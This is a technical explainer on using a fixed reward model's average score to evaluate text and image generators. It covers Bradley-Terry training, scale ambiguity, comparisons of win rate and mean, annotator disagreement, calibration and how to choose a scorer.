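# Average reward under a fixed reward model: measuring the quality of generated responses, and bias in the scorer

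## What average reward is and where it is used

Researchers use average reward to compare systems that generate text or images. They give each system the same prompts, score every response with a reward model, and average each system's scores. A reward model is a neural network that maps a prompt and a response to one number, where a higher number means a more preferred response. Developers train it on comparisons in which people or other AI models chose one response over another.

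Most reward models are built for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with ChatGPT. In RLHF, developers adjust a language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. The same kind of network can also grade a finished system, and in that role it is called the scorer. A "system" here is a generator together with its decoding settings, the rules that turn its probabilities into text, because one model can produce quite different responses under different settings.

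### How a reward model is made

Reward models are trained on large sets of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the one that an annotator chose. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of 112,000 training samples in which crowd workers picked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. For images, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) gathered 1.17 million comparisons in *HPSv3*. Some came from users of the image service Midjourney, and 9 to 19 annotators judged each of the other pairs.

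*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model. The developer starts with an existing language model, which computes a long vector of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and adds a small linear layer called a head. The network reads the prompt and response as one sequence, and the head converts the last token's vector into a single number, the reward.

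Nobody tells the network what that number ought to be. The labels record only choices, so training needs an assumption that links two rewards to a choice. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the chance of choosing one response over another a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(response 1 chosen over response 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

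Suppose two replies to the same question have rewards of 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the probability that an annotator picks the first reply is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Rewards of 7.0 and 6.0 would give the same probability because the formula uses only the difference. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit.

The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose the first reply, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and if the annotator chose the second, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean loss over all pairs. This raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, most strongly where the network had the order wrong. Lambert says it is common to make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues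 (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that further passes can help.

The trained network predicts people's choices imperfectly. The one Khanov and colleagues trained agreed with the annotators on 74.58% of validation pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. HPSv3, Ma and colleagues' model for scoring images, reached 76.9% on the test set from its own dataset.

### The average and its estimate

Write r for the scorer, p for the distribution of prompts and π for the system, treated as a distribution over responses to each prompt. The average reward of π is then

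J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from p and y drawn from π(· | x)

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) reports average reward as "expected reward". Both the prompt and the system's response to it are random.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which a language model has two possible responses to a political prompt, a slanted one with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The scorer gives the slanted response 1 and the neutral response 2, so the average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. Suppose a developer optimises the model for that same reward, with a moderate penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original. The probabilities become 0.77 and 0.23, and the average rises to 1.23. If the developer instead optimises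 for an exaggerated reward model that gives the slanted response 0 and the neutral response 3, the probabilities become 0.31 and 0.69, and the average reward under the original scorer is 1.69. In this last case, the exaggerated model is the guiding reward model, which shapes the system, and the original is the scorer.

No one can list all the responses of a real language model, so researchers estimate the expectation from a sample. With n prompts and one response to each, the estimate is

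(1/n) × [ r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + … + r(xₙ, yₙ) ]

Under greedy decoding, the generator always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt has one response and the average is over prompts only. If the system samples at random, a researcher can draw several responses per prompt and average over those too. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026), which studies language models that produce text by gradual denoising, reports both the average reward over four responses per prompt and the highest of the four rewards.

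The scorer must use the same weights and the same input template (the layout in which the prompt and response reach the network) for every system. The template matters because the head computes the reward from the vector at the last token, so a different closing marker can change the reward of an unchanged response. If anything about the scorer differs between two systems, the gap between their averages combines a difference in responses with a difference in measurement.

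Average rewards are not comparable when they come from different reward models. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on HH-RLHF prompts, an unmodified Qwen model averaged 2.76 and an unmodified Llama model averaged −0.24. A different reward model scored each of them, so the gap of 3.00 doesn't show which gave the better responses.

### Four jobs for one network

Researchers can use a reward model's scores to train a system, choose among its outputs, guide its decoding, or evaluate it. The model computes the scores the same way in each case.

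In RLHF training, the system generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the system's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty on KL divergence from a frozen copy of the system usually limits how far it drifts. Lambert writes the quantity to be maximised as the mean reward over a batch, which is the same formula as the estimate above. Average reward is therefore what RLHF maximises, apart from the penalty.

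A reward model can also pick among responses without any change to the generator. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Lambert illustrates this with a grid of five prompts with four responses each. The rewards for the first prompt are 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-4 keeps the response with 0.7. The average reward is 0.51 across all twenty responses and 0.76 across the five selected ones, an increase of about half. If a developer then fine-tunes the generator on the selected responses, the procedure is called rejection sampling, and the reward model is again being used for training.

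Steering works inside a response, before it is complete. The ARGS method of Khanov and colleagues takes the most probable candidates for the next token, ten of them in the main experiments, and gives each candidate v the score

LM(v) + w × r(text so far, v)

where LM(v) is the language model's own output for the token and w sets the weight of the reward. In its greedy version ARGS appends the candidate with the highest total and repeats the procedure for the next position. Quamar and colleagues work with blocks of tokens instead: the system samples several versions of a block, keeps the one with the highest reward, and continues from there.

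A single study often uses one reward model for more than one of these purposes. Ma and colleagues use HPSv3 to rank image generators, to choose a generator for a given prompt, and then to pick the best image in each round of refinement. Khanov and colleagues measured ARGS with the same reward model that had guided it, which can inflate the result.

### Where the measure appears

Average reward is most routinely used to plot training curves. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, TRL, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, logs the reward model's mean score during training, along with the KL divergence from the starting model. The reward model stays fixed while the language model changes.

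Average reward is also a main result in research on decoding-time alignment, which tries to make a model's responses more preferred without retraining it. Khanov and colleagues reported that ARGS increased average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, though the percentage is hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Two years later, Wang and colleagues used the same measure. With the Qwen model and HH-RLHF prompts, they reported an average reward of 2.76 for the unmodified model, 3.23 for ARGS and 3.33 for ARGS with their own reshaped reward. Unlike some studies in this area, *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses one reward model, the "picker", for best-of-N and another, the "oracle", for the average.

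In image generation, the scorers have their own names, and authors often list them simply as metrics. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) uses PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2, each trained on human comparisons of images. In a larger comparison, Ma and colleagues tested 11 generators on 12,000 prompts and scored all 132,000 images with HPSv3. Kolors had the highest mean score at 10.55, just ahead of Flux-dev at 10.43, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 had the lowest at −0.24.

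### Why researchers use it, and the alternatives

The most obvious reason to use a fixed scorer is cost. Ma and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but too expensive to scale. People compared 100 generated text-image pairs in their user study, while the network scored 132,000. A fixed scorer also gives the same response the same score each time, apart from small numerical noise, so a later researcher can add a new system to an old comparison without recruiting the original annotators again.

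The third attraction is that a reward difference shows how much better one response is than another, at least on the scorer's own scale, while a verdict records only which one won. Some scorers draw finer distinctions than others. HPSv2 gave identical scores to three generators that its successor, HPSv3, separated slightly, at 10.43, 10.27 and 10.26.

The nearest alternative to a reward model is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade or compare responses. Its criteria are written in the prompt, where anyone can read and revise them, and it can output an explanation with its decision. A reward model's criteria are implicit in its training pairs, and it outputs only a number, but it can be far smaller. Malik and colleagues tested both in 2025 on tasks that mostly required picking the one good response out of four. The best scalar reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged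 84.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge averaged 79.5. On mathematics, Gemini scored higher, with 89.8 against 77.6.

A win rate is the share of prompts on which one system's response is preferred to another's. The preferences can come from people, an LLM judge or a reward model. A win rate counts every prompt equally, however narrow the win, whereas in an average reward one heavy loss can cancel many narrow wins. Papers often report both. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses on 300 prompts, and in the Qwen setting above, their version of ARGS won or tied against the original 66.7% of the time. This supports the rise in average reward, but less strongly than it first appears, because two identical systems would tie every time and score 100%.

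Benchmarks of correct answers measure something different from average reward. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with the question of which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Average reward was made for the second kind of question. It can also be computed for the first kind, but a wrong answer can receive a higher reward than a right one. The leading reward model scored 77.6 on mathematics, which means it gave the highest reward to a wrong solution in more than a fifth of the problems.

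### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Long before RLHF, researchers in machine translation and summarisation built automatic metrics to score generated text. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models perform the same task, since both estimate the quality of a generated text and aim to match human judgment. For example, researchers introduced BLEURT as a learned metric in 2020, entered it in the yearly evaluation of translation metrics, and then tried it as a reward model for training. Yet Gehrmann finds that researchers in the two areas have mostly ignored each other's work and so have run into the same problems separately, such as sensitivity to misleading surface patterns.

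To test this, Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for keywords. Citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total. Reward-model papers cited their own field in almost 40% of cases, and metrics papers in about 15 to 20%. Gehrmann advises caution about these numbers because the keywords for reward models included "policy" and "reinforcement", which also match a good deal of general reinforcement learning, while the keywords for metrics were only "metric" and its plural. The low rate of citation between the fields is more reliable, as it held up with smaller samples of papers.

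In a second test, Gehrmann ran an old translation metric, CometKiwi, on a new reward-model benchmark. The task was to identify which of two translations human raters had scored higher, on a set of hard cases where guessing gets 50%. The original study had concluded that such cases call for more sophisticated methods, but it had not tested any translation metrics. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, which dates from 2022 and has 550 million parameters, with the two best models in the original results, both large general-purpose language models.

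| Accuracy on hard cases (%) | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

Gehrmann concludes that CometKiwi, the small metric, does best on translations out of English. This is true of the average over the two target languages, though Aya Expanse is a point ahead on German. On translations into English, CometKiwi is well behind GPT-4o and not far above chance. The result shows that the benchmark's creators left out a strong baseline that needs very little compute, but not that old metrics beat new models in general.

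Another experiment, on whether a summary is faithful to the original article, supports the same conclusion. Ratings from prompted language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with human judgments at 0.42 to 0.50, while a dedicated metric trained on data from the same source reached 0.59.

Gehrmann recommends that the two fields share methods but stay separate, with neither reward models nor metrics replacing the other. Metrics tend to measure one well-defined aspect of quality so that different organisations can compare results, whereas a reward model for training has to cover many tasks at once and often encodes one organisation's policies, such as which requests to refuse. Another reason is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

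## What a difference in average reward says about preferences

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two rewards into the chance that an annotator picks one response over the other. Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so their choices constrain differences within a prompt and nothing else. Suppose someone takes a trained reward model r and adds to every score an amount C(x), which depends on the prompt x but not on the response y:

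r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

For any two responses to that prompt, C(x) cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

r and r′ give the same predicted probabilities and the same training loss, so preference data cannot separate them, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. The ambiguity remains at any sample size, according to Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Bias Substitution*. C(x) could be 3 for a question about cooking and −2 for a question about tax. A trained network outputs definite numbers, but their general level on each prompt comes from the network's starting weights and the way it generalises between prompts, not from the annotators' choices.

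*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) studies training on comparisons between responses to different prompts. Enough of these comparisons would leave one free constant for the whole reward scale instead of one for each prompt, but the comparisons are usually between responses to the same prompt.

Averaging over prompts carries the shift into the average reward of a system π:

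J′(π) = J(π) + E[ C(x) ], with x drawn from p

The second term could be any number, so a single average does not show how good a system is. But the term does not depend on the system, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts the averages of two systems that answered the same prompts, and the difference is meaningful. If one system answers coding questions and the other answers cooking questions, the difference between their averages also includes the difference between two arbitrary constants.

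Doubling every reward keeps each pair of responses in the same order but changes the strength of the implied preference. A gap of 1.0, which stood for a 73% preference, becomes a gap of 2.0, which stands for 88%. In theory, Bradley-Terry training therefore fixes the unit of reward at one point of log-odds. In practice, the unit varies from scorer to scorer because training length, regularisation and label noise stretch or compress the gaps, and developers train some scorers with other losses. Lamparth and colleagues note that when a reward model is used to train a system, multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing the weight of the KL penalty by c, so two reward models that rank every pair alike can still produce different systems.

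Averages from different scorers therefore differ in both zero and unit, and matching the end points of their scales doesn't make them comparable. *RewardVerse* (2026) compares six reward models for video on the same test set, after mapping all their scores onto a range from 1 to 5. VideoReward and VideoScore-v1.1 gave mostly low scores, while VisionReward and VideoScore-v2 scored many of the same videos near the top of the range. Only Q-Scorer spread its scores broadly, and even its mean differed from that of the human ratings.

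*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) instead divides each reward gap by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the test set, to allow for arbitrary differences in scale. This helps with the unit, but the standard deviation is taken across prompts, so it includes the variation in C(x), which is also arbitrary. Taking the standard deviation of within-prompt differences would avoid that. The simplest course is to score every system with one reward model, as *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) does whenever it compares different language models.

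### Setting a zero

Average rewards are easier to interpret when zero marks a known reference. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. After training, they shifted its outputs so that the reference summaries, written by the people who wrote the posts, had a mean score of 0. A system with a mean score of 0.5 on those posts is therefore half a point above the human summaries on average. But they applied the same shift to every post, so each post kept its own arbitrary constant, and a score of 0.5 on a single post did not mean that the summary beat the reference for that post. For their main result, they instead reported how often people preferred a system's summary to the reference. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback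 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model ten times the size 43% of the time.

Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt goes further, because it removes C(x) for each prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the result is the log-odds that people prefer the response to the reference. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used two kinds of reference when they trained language models. For harmlessness, they used a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". A refusal is a poor benchmark for helpfulness, so for that they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and subtracted the 85th percentile of those responses' rewards. An evaluator can use either method but has to say which, because a system that averages −0.5 against the 85th percentile may still be better than the model it started from.

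Another option is to subtract the average reward of a set of baseline responses to each prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using the system's own responses as the baseline, which stabilises reinforcement learning. In an evaluation, this would make every system average exactly zero, so the baseline responses have to come from one fixed system. Subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't change the gap between two systems on the same prompts, because the same amount comes off both scores.

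### Percentage gains

If system A averages 6 and system B averages 5, A's lead is 20% of B's score. Adding 5 to every reward changes no predicted preference, but the averages become 11 and 10, and the lead falls to 10%. Subtracting 5 from the original rewards makes B's average 0, which leaves the percentage undefined. An author could obtain almost any percentage by choosing the constant. The 19.56% gain that Khanov and colleagues reported for ARGS is a relative gain in average reward like these.

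A percentage makes sense when both of its numbers are differences. In the Qwen experiments of Wang, Lin and colleagues, ARGS raised the average reward by 0.47, and the version with a reshaped reward raised it by 0.57. The second gain is about 21% larger than the first, and shifting or rescaling the rewards would not change that percentage.

### Mean reward against win rate

Suppose two systems answer ten prompts. B's response scores 0.3 higher than A's on nine of them and 4 lower on the tenth. The mean difference is (4 − 9 × 0.3)/10 = 0.13 in A's favour, yet B has the higher score on 90% of the prompts. A third summary applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each prompt and averages the probabilities. A gap of 0.3 gives B a probability of 0.574, and a gap of −4 gives it 0.018, so B's expected share of human choices is

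(9 × 0.574 + 0.018)/10 ≈ 0.519

People would choose B about 51.9% of the time, although A has the higher mean. Averaging first and then applying the formula to the mean difference of 0.13 would give the opposite result, that people choose A 53.2% of the time.

The probability is also sensitive to the scorer's unit. If the true gaps were half as large as the scorer's, the verdict would change:

| Summary | Scorer's gaps | Gaps halved |
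|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | A ahead by 0.13 | A ahead by 0.065 |
| Share of prompts with the higher score | B, 90% | B, 90% |
| Expected share of human choices | B, 51.9% | A, 50.4% |

The third summary comes to agree with the mean if we shrink the gaps further, and with the count of wins if we stretch them.

Some papers calculate the win rate from the mean, which hides such conflicts. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* takes the scores of 200 responses before and after reinforcement learning, treats each set as a normal distribution, and calculates the chance that a draw from one exceeds a draw from the other. This formula always gives more than 50% to the system with the higher mean. In the ten-prompt case, it would favour A even though A scores lower on nine prompts. Counting wins prompt by prompt avoids the problem and requires no extra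 scoring.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue mathematically for win rate. They ask which measures of a system depend only on preference data, and they set two conditions. For a single prompt, response and opposing response, the measure must rise with P, the probability that people prefer the response to the opposing one. When there are many, it must weight each prompt, response and opposing response by how often it occurs. They prove that only averages of h(P), where h is an increasing function, satisfy both conditions. If h(P) is P, the measure is the ordinary win rate. If h(P) is the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the measure is the system's average reward minus its opponent's.

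Average reward is thus a member of the same family, with a strong extra assumption and an uneven weighting. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that they prefer A to C 77.8% of the time, but real people may not. The weighting is steepest where nearly everyone agrees. Moving from a response that 99% of people prefer to the reference to one that 99.9% prefer adds 2.3 points of reward, as much as moving from 50% to 91%. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues doubt that a person would see much difference between the 99% and 99.9% responses if the reference is already good, or that a learned reward model could reliably tell them apart.

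A Bradley-Terry gap measures how consistently people choose one response over another, which is different from how much they care. Nearly everyone will prefer a reply without a typo to the same reply with one, so the gap may be large even when little is at stake. This weakens the usual argument for the mean, which is that it accounts for severity while a win rate treats all prompts alike. The argument has some merit, since nine slightly smoother answers do not make up for a tenth that tells a patient to take the wrong dose. But a gap of 4 on that tenth prompt means that about 98% of people would choose A's response, which doesn't show that B's response is dangerous.

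The mean also has the practical advantage of always producing a consistent ranking. Pairwise win rates can form a cycle even when they all come from one scorer. Suppose system A scores 3, 1 and 2 on three prompts, B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 1, 2 and 3. A beats B on two prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, but all three have a mean of 2. Measuring win rates against one fixed opponent avoids the cycle because each system gets a single number, but the order may then depend on the opponent.

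Wang, Nagpal and colleagues offer a compromise, originally for training. They subtract the reference score from each reward and apply ln σ to the result, where σ is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. Losses below the reference then count almost in full, while gains above it soon level off. In the ten-prompt case, suppose A's responses to the first nine prompts score the same as the reference. If A's response to the tenth is 4 points above the reference and B's is level with it, B's transformed mean is higher by 0.06. If A's is level and B's is 4 points below, A's transformed mean is higher by 0.21. The raw mean favours A by 0.13 in both cases, because it doesn't distinguish an excellent answer from A from a very bad one from B.

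The win rate is the better summary for questions such as which system users would pick more often. The mean is better when large gaps matter more than small ones and the scorer's large gaps are believable. It makes sense to report both and, when they disagree, to read the responses with the largest gaps. In the example, a single prompt determines which system has the higher mean, and a person can check in a minute whether B's answer to it was poor or the scorer made a mistake.

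### Annotators who disagree

We have so far treated people as sharing one set of preferences, but most datasets pool the choices of many annotators, and the reward model has no input identifying who made each choice. *PEBS* (2026) describes the result as a fit to an average rater who matches no individual annotator, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calls this average rater a "mythical user".

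Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to mixed preferences pools them by ranking responses by their Borda count. The Borda count of a response is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another response, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each response any score, and comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the result is best read as describing a tendency.

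Their main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If, for illustration, 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10, mentioning it raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But users prefer the response without the mention in four out of five comparisons, so mentioning the grant lowers the fitted reward by ln 4, or about 1.39. A system that mentions the grant therefore gets a lower average reward on these prompts than one that leaves it out, although it does more good on average. The reward would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 units instead of 10, because they would make the same choices.

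This last point holds generally. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from pooled comparisons, however many there are, because a choice does not record how much the annotator cared. In many cases, the order learned from comparisons does match the order of average benefit. Given a mild technical condition, they match if annotators' departures from the average follow the same distribution for every response, as ordinary noise might. They can differ when one response divides people more than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think that giving strong preferences more weight would always be better, since it could give control to the people with the most extreme views.

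A Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses, where 57% of people prefer A to B, 57% prefer A to C, and 82% prefer B to C. The fitted rewards are about 0.76 for A, 0.90 for B and 0 for C. B gets a higher reward than A because it does so well against C. A system that usually produced responses like B would therefore have a higher average reward than one that usually produced responses like A, but would lose to it in a direct vote.

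Annotators can also disagree because they were given different instructions. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one, and researchers usually train one reward model on both sets. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

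| Training data | Harmful reply scored higher (%) | Agreement on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |

An average reward from the combined model mixes the two standards in proportions that nobody chose. Reporting a separate average from each single-purpose model would show whether a system had become more helpful but less safe.

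The same paper proposes a way to detect such mixtures. Its reward models output a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. The method uses these distributions to calculate the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. In one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together. A low value is a sign that the average hides disagreement, but it doesn't identify who disagrees. Showing that a system serves a minority badly still requires judgments from that minority.

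### Calibration of reward gaps

A scorer is calibrated if the gap between two responses' scores correctly predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. For example, among pairs with a gap of 1.0, annotators should pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging reward models by their calibration, their accuracy on new pairs and their effects in use, and warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

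Sun and colleagues list the conditions under which a gap in reward can be converted to the share of annotators who prefer the higher-scoring response. Each response must have a definite underlying value. Each annotator must add a personal bias to each value and choose the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases must follow a standard logistic distribution across annotators. If it followed a standard normal distribution instead, a gap of 1.0 would mean that 84% of annotators preferred the higher-scoring response. The order of the responses would be the same either way, so these assumptions matter more for interpreting a gap than for choosing the better of two responses.

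The standard calibration test groups predictions into bins by probability, compares the mean prediction in each bin with the observed frequency, and averages the absolute differences, weighted by the number of cases per bin. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) ran this test on reward models from RewardBench 2, using the predicted probability that each of four candidate responses was the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but not always, so a scorer that ranks high on the leaderboard can still produce gaps of the wrong size. Calibration and accuracy were most closely related for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and least for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small error in mathematics or instruction-following can make a whole answer wrong, which leaves less room for degrees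 of quality. Their test uses the benchmark's own labels, so it measures agreement with a designated best answer rather than with the share of people who prefer it.

Calibration is also measured over groups of pairs. A scorer could assign a gap of 1.0 both to pairs that split people evenly and to pairs on which 96% of people agree, and still pass a calibration test if the two kinds were equally common. *InfAlign* (2024) suggests that the meaning of a gap varies by prompt. It reports a helpfulness reward model's scores for 100 responses to each of ten prompts and compares each score with the response's rank. The relation between score and rank changed with the prompt, so the same gain in reward could move a response past many others on one prompt and few on another. The comparison did not use human choices, and a correct Bradley-Terry scorer could show the same pattern if some prompts produced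 more varied responses than others.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that an LLM judge calibrated on one distribution of comparisons can be biased on another. The same applies to a reward model. Its developer may have checked its calibration on pairs from older and weaker systems, where one response was often clearly worse, while an evaluator wants to compare two strong systems with similar responses. To convert a reward gap between those two systems into the share of people who prefer one system's responses, the evaluator needs some human choices between their responses.

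## Choosing the reward model that will score

An evaluator can rule out many reward models before collecting any human judgments. Four requirements matter, roughly in this order. The reward model must have learned the quality the evaluator wants to measure, be accurate on the kind of prompts and responses being compared, rank whole systems much as people would, and be independent of the systems it scores.

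The training data are the best guide to what a reward model has learned. The model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained only on harmlessness choices did no better than guessing on helpfulness, so it can't measure helpfulness, even if it does well on safety. Other models combine several qualities. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the public reward model ArmoRM has separate objectives for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. The weight of each quality in its average reward therefore changes with the prompt set.

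Some qualities don't need a reward model. For example, a short program can check a word limit more reliably than a reward model can. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to check properties like length and format, and a language model to judge the rest.

### Accuracy on individual responses

Researchers usually test a reward model on prompts for which they already know the better response, and count how often the model scores that response higher. RewardBench, the most widely used test, pairs one good response with one bad one, so guessing gets 50%. In its successor, RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, most of the 1,865 prompts have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from people's real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Leading reward models score 20 or more points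 lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

The benchmark has six domains, and the final score is their plain average. Here are the results for two scalar reward models and one LLM judge:

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | QRM-Gemma-2 (27B) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A factual error | 84.6 | 78.5 | 73.3 |
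| Precise instruction-following | 160 | Breaking a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 37.2 | 54.4 |
| Mathematics | 183 | A wrong solution | 77.6 | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| Safety | 450 | Complying or refusing when it should not | 96.7 | 95.8 | 90.3 |
| Focus | 495 | Drifting off the question | 98.4 | 95.4 | 92.1 |
| Ties | 102 | A wrong answer where several are right | 81.2 | 83.2 | 67.2 |
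| Average | | | 84.1 | 76.7 | 75.4 |

QRM-Gemma-2 has a higher average than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but scores 17 points lower on instruction-following, where it is only 12 points above chance. Claude would be the better scorer for comparing how well systems follow formatting rules, despite its lower average. Training can also create such a gap. In *VERA* (2026), further training on general preferences reduced an 8-billion-parameter LLM judge's accuracy on safety from 81% to 50%, while improving it in the other five domains.

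A June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM* still lists the Skywork model as the best scalar reward model on RewardBench 2. Jia and colleagues report that their system, OpenRS, outperformed strong open scalar models on the benchmark. OpenRS prompts an unmodified language model to write criteria for each pair of responses and compare the responses on each criterion. A lead of about one point means little on a benchmark of this size, since sampling error alone is about one point on each average.

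Published averages are not always comparable, because papers treat the Ties domain differently. In this domain, a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several right answers, and the official score depends partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. *VERA* only has its judges select an answer, so it warns that its averages are not comparable with the published ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves the domain out, which reduces the benchmark to 1,763 prompts. Comparing scorers on the domain closest to the planned evaluation is safer.

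Scorers are less accurate when responses contain more than text. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which tests judgments of images and of mixed text and images, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the response that human experts preferred in 66–75% of cases, while people did so in more than 90%.

### Ranking whole systems

Accuracy on pairs of responses is different from accuracy in ranking systems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures both with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. The benchmark includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous language models. The votes cover 20 models. For each scorer, Frick and colleagues calculated how often it agreed with the individual votes, leaving out ties. They also ranked the 20 models by the scorer's preferences and compared this ranking with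 the human one, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Scorer | Agreement with votes (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.7 | 0.96 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 0.76 |
| Response length alone | 59.8 | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, the Skywork model had the lowest agreement of all the scorers tested, lower even than a length-only baseline. Yet its ranking of the 20 models was almost the same as the human one, while the baseline ranked them badly.

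A scorer that gets more pairs wrong can still be better at ranking systems, because random errors average out over many prompts and errors that favour one system do not. Suppose people prefer system A's response to system B's on 60% of prompts. One scorer gets 40% of the pairs wrong, at random. It scores A higher on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of prompts, so with a few thousand prompts it will usually rank A first. A second scorer gets only 15% of the pairs wrong, but always in B's favour, perhaps because B's responses are longer. It scores A higher on only 60 − 15 = 45% of prompts, so it ranks B first.

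Rank correlation is closer to an evaluator's task, but Frick and colleagues built their rankings from pairwise preferences, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee that average rewards would produce the same order. The 20 models also differed widely in quality, so a scorer can rank them well overall and still be unreliable for two systems of similar quality, which is the usual comparison in a research paper.

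### Which benchmark scores predict usefulness

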